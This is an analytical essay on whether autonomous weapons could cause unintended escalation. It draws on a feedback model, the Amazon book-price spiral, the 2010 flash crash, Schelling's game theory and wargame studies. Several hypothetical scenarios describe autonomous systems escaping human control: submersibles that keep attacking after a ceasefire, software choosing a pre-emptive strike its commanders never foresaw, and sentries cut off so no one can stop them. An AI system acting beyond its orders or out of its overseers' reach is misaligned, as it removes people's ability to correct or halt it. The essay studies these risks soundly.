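| 1.2 | about 56,000 | 1.44 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.002 | 0.81 |

With a gain of 1.2, the difference between 56,000 and 1.44 comes entirely from speed. With a gain of 0.9 the exchange dies out at any speed, and faster software only makes it die out sooner. Taking logarithms shows why:

$$\ln\frac{A(t)}{A_0} = \frac{t}{\tau}\,\ln g$$

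Speed determines $t/\tau$, the number of responses. The response rules determine $\ln g$, which is positive when the gain is above 1 and negative when it is below. Greater speed therefore accelerates whatever growth or decay the rules produce.

If the gain is above 1 and the responses come quickly, how far the exchange escalates depends heavily on how soon people stop it. With a gain of 1.2 and one response a second, the responses are about 6 times as strong as the first act after 10 seconds and about 237 times as strong after 30 seconds.

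The gain can reach 1.2 even when both sides program exactly proportionate responses. If each side's sensors overestimate incoming attacks by 20 per cent, each side will return 1.2 times what it received while recording its response as equal to the attack. By contrast, a gun that only shoots down incoming missiles has a gain close to zero.

When the two sides follow different rules, the exchange grows if the product of their gains is greater than 1. Blue can therefore partly compensate for an aggressive opponent. If Red's gain is 3, the exchange still dies out as long as Blue's is below one third. But Blue can measure only its own gain beforehand and has to guess Red's. If it guesses too low, the exchange may still grow.

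Even an exchange that dies out can do a lot of damage. With a gain of 0.9, the acts eventually add up to ten times the first one. At one response a second, nearly all of that happens within a minute. At one response every 30 seconds, the total after a minute is only 2.7 times the first act, and people still have a chance to prevent the rest. So speed matters even when the gain is below 1, although it cannot turn a shrinking exchange into a growing one.

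The figure of 56,000 is not a forecast, because the model represents the strength of an attack as a single number, keeps the gain constant and assumes an unlimited supply of weapons. Real response rules would probably contain thresholds and ceilings.

### A price war over a biology book

The same arithmetic drove the price of a textbook to $23.7 million in April 2011. Biologist Michael Eisen's *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* describes how a researcher in his laboratory tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, which was out of print. Used copies on Amazon started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost about $1.73 million.

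Eisen worked out the sellers' rules by watching the prices change. Once a day a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook, apparently to undercut it slightly. Some hours later bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen's best guess is that bordeebook didn't have the book and charged more to cover the cost of buying profnath's copy if a customer ordered it.

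The product of the two multipliers is about 1.268, so both prices rose by almost 27 per cent a day. Eisen watched them from 8 to 18 April, according to January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011), which relays a CNN report. Ten daily rounds multiply a price by about 10.8, which takes bordeebook's price on the day of the discovery, about 2.2 million dollars, almost exactly to the peak Eisen recorded. On 19 April profnath's price dropped to 106.23 dollars, and bordeebook's soon fell too.

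Profnath's rule always cut the price, so it could never have started a spiral on its own. But its multiplier was only slightly below 1, too high to offset bordeebook's. To stop the rise, profnath would have had to undercut bordeebook by more than 21 per cent. Neither seller could have discovered the problem by examining only its own program.

Altmann and Sauer correctly cite the episode as a runaway interaction between algorithms. But each program changed its price only once a day. At that rate, a price starting near the 135 dollars that bordeebook charged after the reset would have taken about seven weeks to reach the peak. The sellers had plenty of time to step in but evidently weren't watching the prices. Eisen blames the lack of a "sanity check" in the programs, and a simple price ceiling would have been enough to stop the rise. The case is good evidence that two reasonable-looking rules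 can produce a spiral together, but it gives no evidence that speed is the cause.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Speed played a much larger part in the flash crash of 2010. The main account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC, the US regulators of futures and securities markets. Share prices were already down more than 4 per cent that afternoon, amid worries about European government debt. They then fell another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly.

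The trouble began in the market for the E-Mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. By 2:30 p.m. the value of standing offers to buy it had fallen by 55 per cent since the morning. At 2:32 a mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about 4.1 billion dollars. The program aimed to sell an amount equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time, and it sold all the contracts in 20 minutes. The same group had needed more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts in an earlier large sale, which combined manual trading with programs that did consider price and time.

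High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell at very high speed, probably bought the first batch and soon began reselling contracts. Their trading raised the volume, which made the fund's program sell faster. Donald Marron describes this as positive feedback in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010). In the model's terms, the program's gain was above 1 whenever each contract it sold led to more than about eleven contracts of trading in the next minute, because 9 per cent of eleven is roughly one. That is conceivable when traders keep passing the same contracts back and forth. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The price fell by 1.7 per cent in roughly the same period.

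At 2:45:28 the exchange's software stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash* that this safeguard is meant to prevent a chain of automatic orders from pushing the price outside a preset range. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, testified that the price had fallen 12.75 points in about half a second just before the pause. Once trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise. CME Group credits the pause with letting traders supply the buying that the market needed. The company has an interest in saying so, but the timing supports its claim.

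The five-second pause helped by changing the balance of orders, as some of the selling pressure eased and more buyers came in. It was too short for anybody to work out why the market was collapsing. According to the regulators' summary, the fund's program kept selling until about 2:51, while prices were rising rapidly. By then it had sold around 40,000 more contracts, which is more than it sold during the fall. Following the same rule, the program contributed to a crash at 2:44 and did little visible harm at 2:50, because its effect depended on what everybody else in the market was doing. Its owner could not have learned that by testing the program alone.

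The other machines don't seem to have malfunctioned either. Using records of every transaction in the E-Mini, Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders' pattern of trading did not change when prices fell. The regulators relied partly on an early version of this study, so their report is not fully independent evidence. Other researchers have found abnormal patterns in the orders hours before the crash, and there is a dispute about how the fund's program placed its orders. Encyclopedia.pub reports that in 2015 the US Department of Justice charged a trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, with fraud and market manipulation. The charges included using software to place deceptive orders. The military equivalent would be a glint of sunlight staged to deceive.

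The disruption that followed in individual shares is less well known but may be more relevant to weapons. After the fall in the E-Mini, many firms' automated trading systems paused automatically. Each firm then had to judge whether its data were wrong, how much it might lose, and whether there had been a catastrophe it had not yet heard about. Some firms offered to trade smaller amounts or at worse prices, and a significant number withdrew completely. With few buyers and sellers left, some shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000. A single pause for all traders had steadied the E-Mini, but the firms' separate pauses made the disruption worse for many shares. These events took place on one afternoon, and the two markets differed in other ways, so they are not enough to support a general rule.

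### Where the comparison with markets breaks down

The most important difference, as Altmann and Sauer point out, is that an exchange has authority over all its traders and can stop them at the same time. Blue and Red have no such authority above them, and if only Blue's swarm pauses, Red's may destroy it. Whether adversaries could agree on a circuit breaker for weapons is a separate question. Even with a common authority and the rules introduced after 2010, markets suffered another flash crash in August 2015.

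Markets can also undo some of the damage. On the evening of 6 May the exchanges agreed to cancel all trades at prices 60 per cent or more away from those of 2:40 p.m., over 20,000 in total, but nobody can cancel a missile strike after it has happened. A falling price also eventually attracts buyers, who help to stop the fall, while a weakened swarm is more likely to attract another attack. Trading programs interact every day, and Altmann and Sauer wrote in 2017 that small crashes and interventions were a daily occurrence. Engineers can learn from these, whereas two hostile swarms might meet for the first time in the crisis itself.

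In other respects, markets are more dangerous. A trading program can repeat its orders almost indefinitely, but weapons run out. Suppose each side has 103 armed drones, the number of unarmed micro-drones in a swarm the Pentagon demonstrated in 2016. The first act uses up one drone, and each response comes a second later and uses up 1.2 times as many as the act before it. Both sides would have almost no drones left after about 20 seconds, long before the 60 seconds that produced the factor of 56,000. A commander can also confine a swarm to a particular area, so even an uncontrolled fight stays there.

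Weapons must travel too, and a missile may need half an hour to reach the enemy. If the software waits for an impact before firing, people have that half hour to intervene. But if it fires as soon as it detects a launch, both sides could launch all their missiles before the first one lands. Leaders could then prevent the destruction only if their missiles could abort in flight.

Many of the steps from a skirmish to a war still need a political order. Israel's leaders chose to bomb the Syrian airbase in 2018, and President Trump called off the strike on Iran in 2019. But leaders sometimes respond to an attack with a larger one. The 2018 exchange grew from one drone to strikes near Damascus entirely by human decision. A program that could only return fire in kind might have escalated less than the leaders did, though it would have left Russia less time to intervene.

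### What a flash war would require

Two automated forces could escalate each other into a war only if several conditions held at once. Both sides would have to respond automatically, because each round of action and response lasts as long as their reaction times combined. If Blue's software responds in one second and Red's officers take ten minutes, each round lasts ten minutes and one second. Red's slowness may lose it a battle, but it also gives Blue's leaders time to notice what their software is doing.

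The combined gain would have to stay above 1 as the fighting grew. Programs that only intercept incoming weapons would not meet this condition. Programs that retaliate up to a fixed number of shots would meet it only until they reached the limit. Since armed forces keep such rules secret, outsiders can't tell whether any existing pair of forces comes close to meeting the condition.

Before anyone could stop both sides, the fighting would also have to reach something a government would go to war over. This is the hardest condition to meet. A swarm confined to a patch of sea cannot meet it by attacking another swarm. A network that linked the swarm to missile batteries on shore might meet this condition if the batteries could fire without human approval. The danger therefore depends less on the speed of any single weapon than on how many weapons a government connects to the same automatic response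 and what it allows them to attack.

If some of these conditions fail, the fight between the machines would probably last seconds and remain local. Leaders would then hear about destroyed drones, and perhaps dead sailors, and would have two contradictory sets of records. They might conclude that the enemy had started a war. A war in which people escalate an incident caused by machines requires fewer assumptions than one fought entirely by software. Iran's reaction to the loss of Flight 655 is a precedent for the misunderstanding, but not for a resulting war.

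## Do autonomous weapons make it more tempting to strike first?

Autonomous weapons could start fighting by mistake, for example if two swarms misread a glint of sunlight. They may also strengthen or weaken a government's temptation to start a war on purpose because it fears that the other side is about to. The theory of this temptation dates from the 1950s and is fairly exact, but its application to autonomous weapons rests on arguments and invented scenarios, not on observed crises.

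### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), Thomas Schelling describes a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets a burglar who also has one. Both might prefer that the burglar leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. Schelling asks whether such fears can build on each other when both people are rational and understand their predicament.

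With the value of peace set at zero, the inequality behind the Office of Technology Assessment's definition of crisis stability needs only two costs. If striking first costs a leader $a$ and suffering the first strike costs him $b$, he gains by striking once the probability $p$ of an attack satisfies

$$p > \frac{a}{b}$$

If $a$ is 40 and $b$ is 50, the leader gains by striking only when he is more than 80 per cent sure that an attack is coming. If the other side's autonomous weapons raise $b$ to 80 and nothing else changes, including either side's intentions, the threshold falls to 50 per cent. The leader may then strike when he thinks an attack is only slightly more likely than not.

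The formula assumes that an unnecessary first strike costs no more than a justified one. In the version of his argument in *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) gives a more general condition, which compares the odds of an attack with the costs of two mistakes:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{\text{cost of attacking by mistake}}{\text{cost of waiting by mistake}}$$

If the leader waits by mistake, he suffers $b-a$ in extra damage from going second. When $b$ is 80, that is 40, the same as the harm from attacking by mistake, so he strikes once he thinks an enemy attack is more likely than not. But if he puts the harm from starting an unnecessary war at 120, the threshold goes back up to 75 per cent, and he can be quite afraid of an attack and still wait.

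### How one side's fear raises the other's

Schelling found that between calculating players who know the odds, worrying about the other player's worries ("he thinks that I think that he thinks") doesn't add to the danger of an attack. He gave peace a value of 1, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5 and a simultaneous attack 0, and assumed that each player had some chance of attacking irrationally. While both chances stay below 50 per cent, neither player attacks out of fear, and each knows that the other won't. If either chance rises above 50 per cent, both attack at once.

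Fear compounds if each side responds to it by becoming more likely to attack by mistake. A warning system can miss an attack, or it can mistake a seagull for an attacking plane. For a given budget, reducing one kind of error increases the other. A government that feels more threatened sensibly makes its system more sensitive and accepts more false alarms. But a false alarm may lead it to attack, so its opponent is now in greater danger and makes its own system more sensitive too. These adjustments may level off or keep growing, depending on how strongly each side responds to the other.

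Schelling had bombers in mind, but his model suits autonomous weapons well because the software that detects an attack also fires back. Programmers choose how much evidence the software needs before it fires. If Red suspects that Blue has lowered this threshold, Red has a reason to lower its own. Each government then accepts a higher risk of starting a war by accident. This can happen over weeks of software updates, before any weapon fires.

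Fear can also build between rational leaders without a false alarm. *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) models two leaders, each of whom knows what he would lose by acting aggressively but not what the other would lose. A few leaders would attack whatever the other did. Slightly less aggressive leaders would prefer peace, but attack in case they are facing one of those few. This gives everyone more attackers to fear, so leaders who are a little more peaceful attack as well.

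To put invented numbers into their model, suppose that the leaders' costs of aggression are spread evenly between 0 and 100 and that surprising a peaceful opponent brings a gain of 5. Only 5 per cent of leaders would then attack regardless. If the cost of being caught unprepared is $d$, and $d$ is below 100, the share who actually attack is

$$\frac{5}{105-d}$$

When $d$ is 50, about 9 per cent attack. The share rises to 20 per cent at 80 and to half at 95. At 100, everybody attacks, although 95 per cent would have preferred peace if they could have relied on it. Weapons that make a first strike more damaging can therefore cause a war without making anybody more ambitious.

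Baliga and Sjöström find that when very few leaders want to attack whatever the other side does, an exchange of messages that cost nothing to send can make peace almost certain, though a third party can also use messages to increase the fear of attack. Leaders need time to exchange messages, which is one reason to worry about the speed of autonomous weapons. Uncertainty can also promote peace if war is so terrible that a frightened leader would rather back down than fight, as in the game of chicken. A crisis between nuclear powers may be closer to chicken than to Schelling's burglar.

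The outbreak of the First World War is a standard historical example. Germany's war plan required it to defeat France within six weeks, before Russia could fully mobilise, so Russia's mobilisation triggered a German attack on France. Russian officers thought war was inevitable and feared losing it before they had time to fight. Baliga and Sjöström, who take this account from Henry Kissinger, warn that such explanations rest on subjective readings of history. However, the political scientist Dan Reiter claims in the title of a 1995 article, cited by Horowitz and colleagues, that pre-emptive wars "almost never happen". If he is right, leaders' fears usually stay below the threshold for striking first, and lowering it moderately might make little difference.

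### How autonomy could change the costs

Autonomous weapons could raise or lower the threshold. The first two rows of the table repeat the example above, and the others change one or both costs.

| What changes | Cost of striking first | Cost of suffering the first strike | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | 50 | 80% |
| The enemy's swarms are hard to stop | 40 | 80 | 50% |
| The leader's own swarms also make attacking cheaper | 24 | 80 | 30% |
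| The leader's forces are dispersed and mostly survive | 40 | 42 | 95% |
| Machines replace soldiers, which saves 20 either way | 20 | 30 | 67% |

Altmann and Sauer expect autonomous weapons to lower the threshold for attack, and they list three incentives for a premeditated one. Sending machines keeps soldiers out of danger, which reduces the political risk. The machines can be cheap and disposable. Swarms are hard to defend against because they can attack from many directions at once and keep going after losses. A small drone carries only a few hundred grams of explosive, but that could be enough to kill a political leader or disable sensitive equipment.

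They concede that none of the three incentives is radically new by itself, and that a weapon's cheapness does not necessarily make governments more likely to use it. In their view, the combination rewards whoever attacks first. But the first two incentives make any use of force cheaper, whether it comes first or second. A government that can attack cheaply today can also do so next week, after checking whether it needs to, so only the difficulty of defence gives it a reason to attack early.

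Saving soldiers' lives reduces a leader's losses both from striking first and from being struck first. In the last row of the table, both losses fall by the same amount, but the threshold still drops from 80 to 67 per cent because the disadvantage of going second is now a larger share of what the leader stands to lose. If both losses fell by the same percentage, the threshold would not change.

Autonomous weapons may also reduce the political risk of attacking by less than Altmann and Sauer suggest. They quote Christof Heyns, then a UN special rapporteur, who said that drones make it easier for states to use deadly force on other states' territory. But *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (Leys 2018) cites a study by James Walsh, which found that people hold civilian and military leaders no less responsible when an autonomous weapon causes a bad outcome, such as a lethal malfunction.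 A leader who sends machines instead of soldiers may therefore avoid blame for losing troops but still be blamed if the machines kill bystanders.

Whether cheap drones survive a first strike depends largely on where they are when it comes. The US Navy has tested releasing micro-drones from two fighter jets. If each jet carried 50 armed drones, an enemy could destroy all 100 with two missiles by hitting the jets on the runway, which would invite attack. Missiles with several warheads created the same problem in the Cold War, since one incoming warhead could destroy many and their owner had to launch them before they were hit or lose them. If a military planner instead put the same 100 drones in 100 separate trucks, the enemy would need to find and hit every truck, and would have less reason to attack.

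A better chance of surprise can also make striking first more tempting. In one version of Schelling's model, peace is stable as long as the chance of an attack is below $1-Qh$, where $h$ is the value of victory compared with peace and $Q$ is each side's chance of surprising the other. If $h$ is 0.8 and $Q$ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the limit falls from 60 to 28 per cent. Altmann and Sauer expect autonomous weapons to be stealthier because they can operate without radio signals, which would raise $Q$.

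Schelling concluded from this that a country can gain by weakening its own ability to surprise its enemy, or even by paying to improve the enemy's warning system. He compared the two sides to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on their shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because otherwise they can't do business. But the enemy has to be able to see that the country has weakened this ability, which is hard when the ability depends on software.

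### Fear of losing at machine speed

The defence researcher Burgess Laird applies the argument to a future confrontation between the United States and Russia in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020). If American autonomous weapons can act at machine speed, Russia's leaders may fear a sudden attack that would leave their country much weaker, and feel pressure to strike first. Once a war had begun, fear of a rapid defeat could lead them to escalate, possibly to nuclear weapons. Laird also worries that the fighting could move faster than political decisions, leaving no time to exchange signals or consider ways to de-escalate.

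In Laird's account, only one side needs advanced autonomous weapons, whereas Altmann and Sauer expect their escalatory mechanism only when both sides have them. Laird thought that Russia was short of money, so it would not try to match American investment and would rely more on nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. The Zaporizhzhia strike of July 2026 suggests that Russia has not ignored the technology, but it doesn't show that it has matched the large coordinated swarms Laird had in mind.

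Machine speed could shorten a war without changing who wins. *Risky Business*, published by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, reports Horowitz's view that fighting at machine speed can bring a faster victory but also a faster defeat. Missiles and ships still take time to travel, so a country is unlikely to lose a war in seconds. It could lose its main radars, airfields or command posts in the first hours, though, which might be enough to frighten its leaders. Horowitz argues that countries with nuclear weapons already plan for stressful, fast-moving conventional defeats, so a quick defeat would not necessarily undermine deterrence.

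### Threats, promises and accidents

A leader's estimate of whether an attack is coming depends on the other side's threats and promises, and on whether the leader believes them. Leys explores this with five imagined crises, loosely modelled on real events and weapons. They are meant to illustrate how autonomous weapons could affect a crisis, so they don't show how often each effect would occur.

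In one crisis scenario, Congress wants to replace American soldiers on the border between North and South Korea with robotic sentries. The soldiers are too few to stop an invasion, but they deter one mainly because, as Schelling put it, "they can die", and an American president could hardly ignore their deaths. No president would face the same pressure to respond if robots were destroyed. South Korea might therefore doubt that the United States would defend it, and might build its own nuclear weapons.

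The United States could try to restore the threat by programming the sentries to attack North Korea automatically if enough troops crossed the border. To make the threat convincing, it would also have to program them to cut off communication, so that no president could stop the attack. Leys points out that a computer glitch or a large military exercise might then start a war that nobody wanted.

In another crisis, a Middle Eastern dictatorship with good air defences threatens a refugee camp. An American president who hesitates to risk pilots could promise air strikes by stealthy autonomous aircraft instead, which makes the threat easier to believe. In Korea, removing people weakens the American commitment, because the threat there depends on American lives being at stake. The strikes in the Middle East might also encourage other countries to speed up their own programmes. Leys notes that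 China began modernising its forces after seeing American precision weapons destroy much of Iraq's army in the early 1990s.

Promises to stop attacking are harder to keep if nobody can reach the weapons. Leys imagines a war in the South China Sea in which the United States orders autonomous submersibles to sink any Chinese warship they meet. The two sides then destroy much of each other's communications. Two weeks later they agree to a ceasefire, but the news never reaches the submersibles, and one sinks a Chinese cruiser. American officials have to admit that they can't call the others off, and China abandons the peace talks. The navy could have programmed the submersibles to stop attacking after a week without new orders. But an enemy could then disarm them by jamming their communications for a week, and resistance to jamming is one of the reasons to make weapons autonomous.

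Even weapons that can receive orders may misread signals. Laird's commentary for RAND describes an enemy that reduces its attacks to show restraint or make room for negotiations. Software designed to exploit every tactical opportunity might treat the lull as a chance to attack harder. It might also mistake a show of resolve for preparations for an imminent attack. People make both mistakes too, but an ambassador can tell a person that the lull was deliberate.

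Two of the scenarios suggest that autonomy might make it easier to avoid a war. In the first, a Russian air-defence battery shoots down a Turkish jet carrying politicians, and Russia blames the autonomous targeting system, a claim nobody can check. Leys thinks this uncertainty could help the United States, which has promised to defend Turkey, because it could treat the attack as an accident and call for an inspection instead of retaliating. He concedes that leaders might still hold the weapon's owner responsible. A government that had attacked deliberately could also use this excuse. If governments expected others to accept it, a limited first strike would become less risky.

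In the other, four autonomous aircraft escort an American fighter through airspace that China claims. A Chinese drone comes so close that one escort rams it to protect the fighter. Because no pilot has died, both governments can more easily let the matter drop, but they also send more drones. Leys concludes that autonomous weapons may make crises over disputed territory more common but less dangerous. That could still increase the total risk of war. If such crises became three times as common and each was half as likely to lead to war, the expected number of wars would rise by half. Evidence on how people react to the loss of a machine can test only part of this argument, because it doesn't show how many more patrols governments would send.

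The same uncertainty makes war more likely in the submersible scenario. That war begins when an American autonomous aircraft classifies a Chinese air-defence radar as hostile and attacks it pre-emptively. The fight destroys both machines and their records, so each government accuses the other. Leys warns that software may adopt a pre-emptive strategy that its commanders never foresaw. A first strike would then happen without any leader having weighed the consequences.

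### When swarms threaten nuclear forces

The stakes are highest if conventional weapons appear to threaten a country's ability to retaliate with nuclear ones. In Laird's example for RAND, Russian troops have invaded the Baltic states around 2030. As part of its campaign to drive them out, NATO sends swarms against air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic coast. Russia's nuclear forces depend on the same kinds of networks, so Moscow might see the strikes as the start of an attack on its nuclear arsenal and feel pressure to use nuclear weapons while it still could.

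Analysts call this overlap between conventional and nuclear systems "entanglement". If Russia reacted as Laird fears, the escalation would be inadvertent, since NATO would have intended the attack but not what Russia took it to mean. This could happen without a malfunction, or even without autonomy. Laird writes that Russia already sees American precision weapons this way. Altmann and Sauer trace the overlap to the precision munitions and bunker-busting warheads of the 1990s and 2000s, and expect swarms to make it worse because small drones could attack the antennas, sensors and air intakes that nuclear forces need. Even if an attacker had little confidence that this would work, the possibility could make nuclear states more nervous.

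A successful disarming strike would be extremely difficult. Horowitz describes how drones might follow the trucks that carry nuclear missiles, and how sensors in narrow seas might detect passing submarines. But the attacker would still have to hit the trucks, and a truck driving at 40 kilometres per hour can move 10 kilometres in the 15 minutes a weapon might take to arrive. Armed drones already circling overhead would remove most of that delay if they survived air defences. At sea, Horowitz doubts that small underwater drones could carry enough power, or communicate well enough, to follow submarines in real time.

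The attacker would also have to succeed almost everywhere at once. Suppose a country has 50 missile trucks and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 50 is less than 8 per cent, which should deter most attackers. But with the same odds, the defender would expect to have only two or three missiles left, which could frighten it enough to act first.

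Horowitz thinks that such fears, together with the increasing speed of conventional war, could push governments towards two risky policies. One is launch on warning, or firing nuclear missiles after detecting an attack but before the enemy's warheads arrive. The other is pre-delegation, or authorising commanders in advance to launch without further orders. Both protect a country against losing its leaders or missiles in a first strike, but they also make a false alarm like the one in 1983 more dangerous, as Schelling's warning-system model predicts.

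According to NTI, Horowitz sees "some risk" in automating early warning and a potentially large risk in how conventional autonomous weapons affect crisis stability. Pledges to keep people in control of nuclear weapons do not address the second risk, because a swarm of conventional weapons can threaten nuclear forces.

### Which states would take the risk?

Horowitz and colleagues argued in 2019 that the appeal of risky automation depends heavily on how secure a country feels. A government that doubts it could retaliate after a nuclear attack may accept unreliable software if it expects the software to make its response faster or more certain. They also expected a country with weaker conventional forces to rely more on nuclear weapons if automation gave its rival an advantage. The danger would then be greatest in countries that already have the most reason to fear a first strike.

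Horowitz argued in 2026 that the more confident nuclear states are in their second-strike capability, the less likely they are to automate in ways that could cause escalation at machine speed. He suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, might be more tempted to do this than the United States, where senior officials have shown little enthusiasm for using AI in core nuclear tasks. If he is right, a country that threatens its rival's nuclear forces with swarms makes the rival more likely to automate those forces in ways that endanger both countries.

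Russia seems to fit. President Putin has described an uncrewed underwater vehicle, now called Poseidon, that would carry a nuclear weapon, though Horowitz notes that its existence is disputed. He also offers another explanation for such projects, which is that authoritarian leaders often distrust their own soldiers and may prefer machines that can't disobey. Russia and North Korea would fit either explanation, so we can't tell from them which matters more. An authoritarian state with secure nuclear forces, or a democracy without them, would be a better test.

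Horowitz expects people to overestimate many AI systems when they are new, distrust them after accidents, and judge them more accurately only with experience. While the systems are new, a government might wrongly believe that AI had made its enemy's missiles or submarines easy to find, and take more chances in a crisis. A false belief that a disarming strike would work could be as dangerous as the real ability to carry one out.

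Horowitz presents the arguments on both sides as logical but says we lack the evidence to choose between them. Armed forces have only begun to bring modern AI into their nuclear systems, and he finds it hard to make "a strong empirical claim, or even a weak one" about the effect on stability.

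## How do people respond when uncrewed or autonomous weapons are involved?

No recorded crisis has involved weapons on both sides that chose their own targets, so the evidence on how people would behave in one is indirect. It comes from exercises in which researchers asked experts to play out invented crises, from governments' decisions after an adversary destroyed one of their drones, and from the war in Ukraine, where software now appears to have picked targets in attacks that killed people. In nearly all of these cases, a person still decided how to respond.

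### RAND's game of thinking machines

The game most directly about autonomous weapons and escalation is the one behind *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND. They set it in a future where China dominates East Asia and the United States, Japan and South Korea are trying to balance against it. Every side has AI and autonomous systems. Players could choose how much autonomy to give their systems, and they used these settings to signal resolve. According to an account by the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research and policy organisation, the game went like this:

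1. China announced that it would impose its will on the region. The United States launched a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, China's central AI system for supporting decisions. The carrier was so old-fashioned that this made little difference.
2. Japan and the United States held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands and set their warships' missile defences to fully autonomous. China simply watched.
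3. On its AI's instructions, China blockaded a single Japanese port with a single destroyer. The Americans could see no point in this, and the blockade failed.
4. China turned to unrestricted submarine warfare and used AI and ship-launched drones to keep Japanese civilian ships in port. It sank a Japanese cargo ship with nobody on board.
5. Japan and the United States sent anti-submarine forces. China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft.
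6. Japan and the United States decided that this was unacceptable and sank a Chinese submarine with its crew. These were the first deaths.
7. China fired missiles at the Japanese and American fleets, causing damage and casualties. The fleets withdrew and China declared victory. The American side said that it would have considered attacking China's carriers next.

Before the game, Wong's team had speculated that robots might destroy each other without anybody caring. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), an interview about her work, Wong recalls that the first deaths "really raised the temperature" and that "it was a different game after that".

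Wong and colleagues conclude that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game, but it is hard to find where speed mattered in the Sasakawa account. The one-ship blockade confused the Americans because they couldn't work out the AI's aim, and it would have confused them just as much if China had taken a month to plan it. China may have seen little risk in attacking a ship and aircraft with nobody on board. Japan and the United States sank the submarine only after several provocations. In its own explanation, the Foundation stresses the machines' unclear reasoning and the low psychological barrier to attacking something uncrewed.

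Machine speed is also difficult to represent in a game. Unless the game runs the software that would control the real weapons, its designers or players have to decide what the machines would do. If they assume that the machines will escalate before anybody can stop them, the game can show how people cope with that escalation, but not whether the assumption is right.

Wong and colleagues also compared how each side combined people and machines. On the American and Japanese side, people made most of the decisions and machines did most of the work at the front. China left many decisions to AI, but its submarine had a crew. RAND considers the Chinese arrangement much more likely to lead to escalation, because machine decisions are harder to predict and losing people creates a stronger desire to retaliate.

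That's plausible, but one game can't show whether the arrangement or the role led to the escalation. The scenario cast China as the country trying to impose its will, and whoever played that part might have escalated with any mixture of forces. The side that had kept people in charge also caused the first deaths. An armed force might even draw the uncomfortable lesson that caution can be a disadvantage, since the more cautious arrangement left Japan and the United States reacting while China chose when to escalate.

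The game also suggested that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, which fits Leys's argument about his imagined plan to replace American soldiers in Korea with robotic sentries. But contrary to his argument, it suggested that other countries might not see the replacement of crewed systems as a weaker commitment.

The autonomous settings had no obvious effect as a signal to China. Outside a game, an adversary would have to rely on what the other side said about its settings.

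Wong and colleagues call their study exploratory and recommend games with more scenarios. Burgess Laird, one of her co-authors, also wrote a RAND commentary on a war in the Baltic that makes similar arguments, so the commentary and the game are not independent evidence.

Another tabletop game, run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution, considered the risk of accidental collisions between American and Chinese uncrewed vehicles. According to Breaking Defense, the expert players thought the United States and its allies should adopt new safety protocols even if China refused to, or agreed and then ignored them. This is evidence of what experts would recommend, but not of whether the protocols would prevent a collision.

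### Losing a drone and losing a crew

A single game has no comparison case, so Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, ran the same crisis seven times and changed the aircraft. He randomly assigned 28 people with American military experience to teams of three to five. Each team acted as a planning cell at a US air operations centre and had 30 minutes to prepare a response for a senior commander.

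In the scenario, an invented country called Katunia is in a territorial dispute with an American ally, Dakastan. Katunia uses a missile to shoot down an unarmed American reconnaissance plane flying over Dakastan, and the wreckage falls on Katunian territory. Four teams learned that the plane was a Predator drone, while three learned that it was an MC-12 and that all four crew members had died.

| | Lost a drone (4 teams) | Lost a crew (3 teams) |
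|---|---|---|
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Would send forces to recover or destroy the wreckage, or retrieve remains | 1, "if easy" | 2 |

The teams that lost a drone still responded to the attack. One moved later flights away from the border and wanted diplomats to condemn Katunia publicly. Another proposed fighter escorts and threatened to use force next time. But they were relaxed about the loss, and one army officer asked, "Where do you bury the survivors?" His team agreed that it was "not going to war over a Predator".

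Players who had lost a crew spoke differently, with one army colonel saying "the gloves are off," but they still tried to limit the fighting. One team overruled a member who wanted to position forces first and use them only if Katunia's behaviour didn't change, but it also rejected a larger attack on Katunia's air defences. It chose to strike one missile site from inside friendly airspace.

Lin-Greenberg expected both calculation and anger to shape the teams' responses. He found some signs of anger, but the teams talked mainly about preventing further attacks, protecting America's reputation and avoiding a wider war. Teams that lost a drone worried more about looking weak than he had expected.

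He acknowledges that seven games are too few for statistical inference, but the type of aircraft probably did make a difference. If it made none, and three of the seven teams were going to recommend strikes anyway, the chance that these would be exactly the three teams that lost a crew is 1 in 35. The size of the difference is uncertain. Even if half of all such teams would recommend strikes after losing a drone, there would be about a 6 per cent chance that none of the four teams that lost one would do so.

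The games also couldn't separate the effect of a crew from the effect of deaths, because four people died whenever the aircraft was crewed. Lin-Greenberg separated the two in a survey of 158 American military officers, who read a similar story and chose one of five responses, from doing nothing to a limited airstrike on the missile site. In the versions with a pilot, the pilot died, was captured or was rescued. On average, officers chose milder responses to an attack on a drone than to an attack on a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived. Deaths therefore don't explain the whole difference. Officers seem to regard an attack on a crewed aircraft as more serious in itself.

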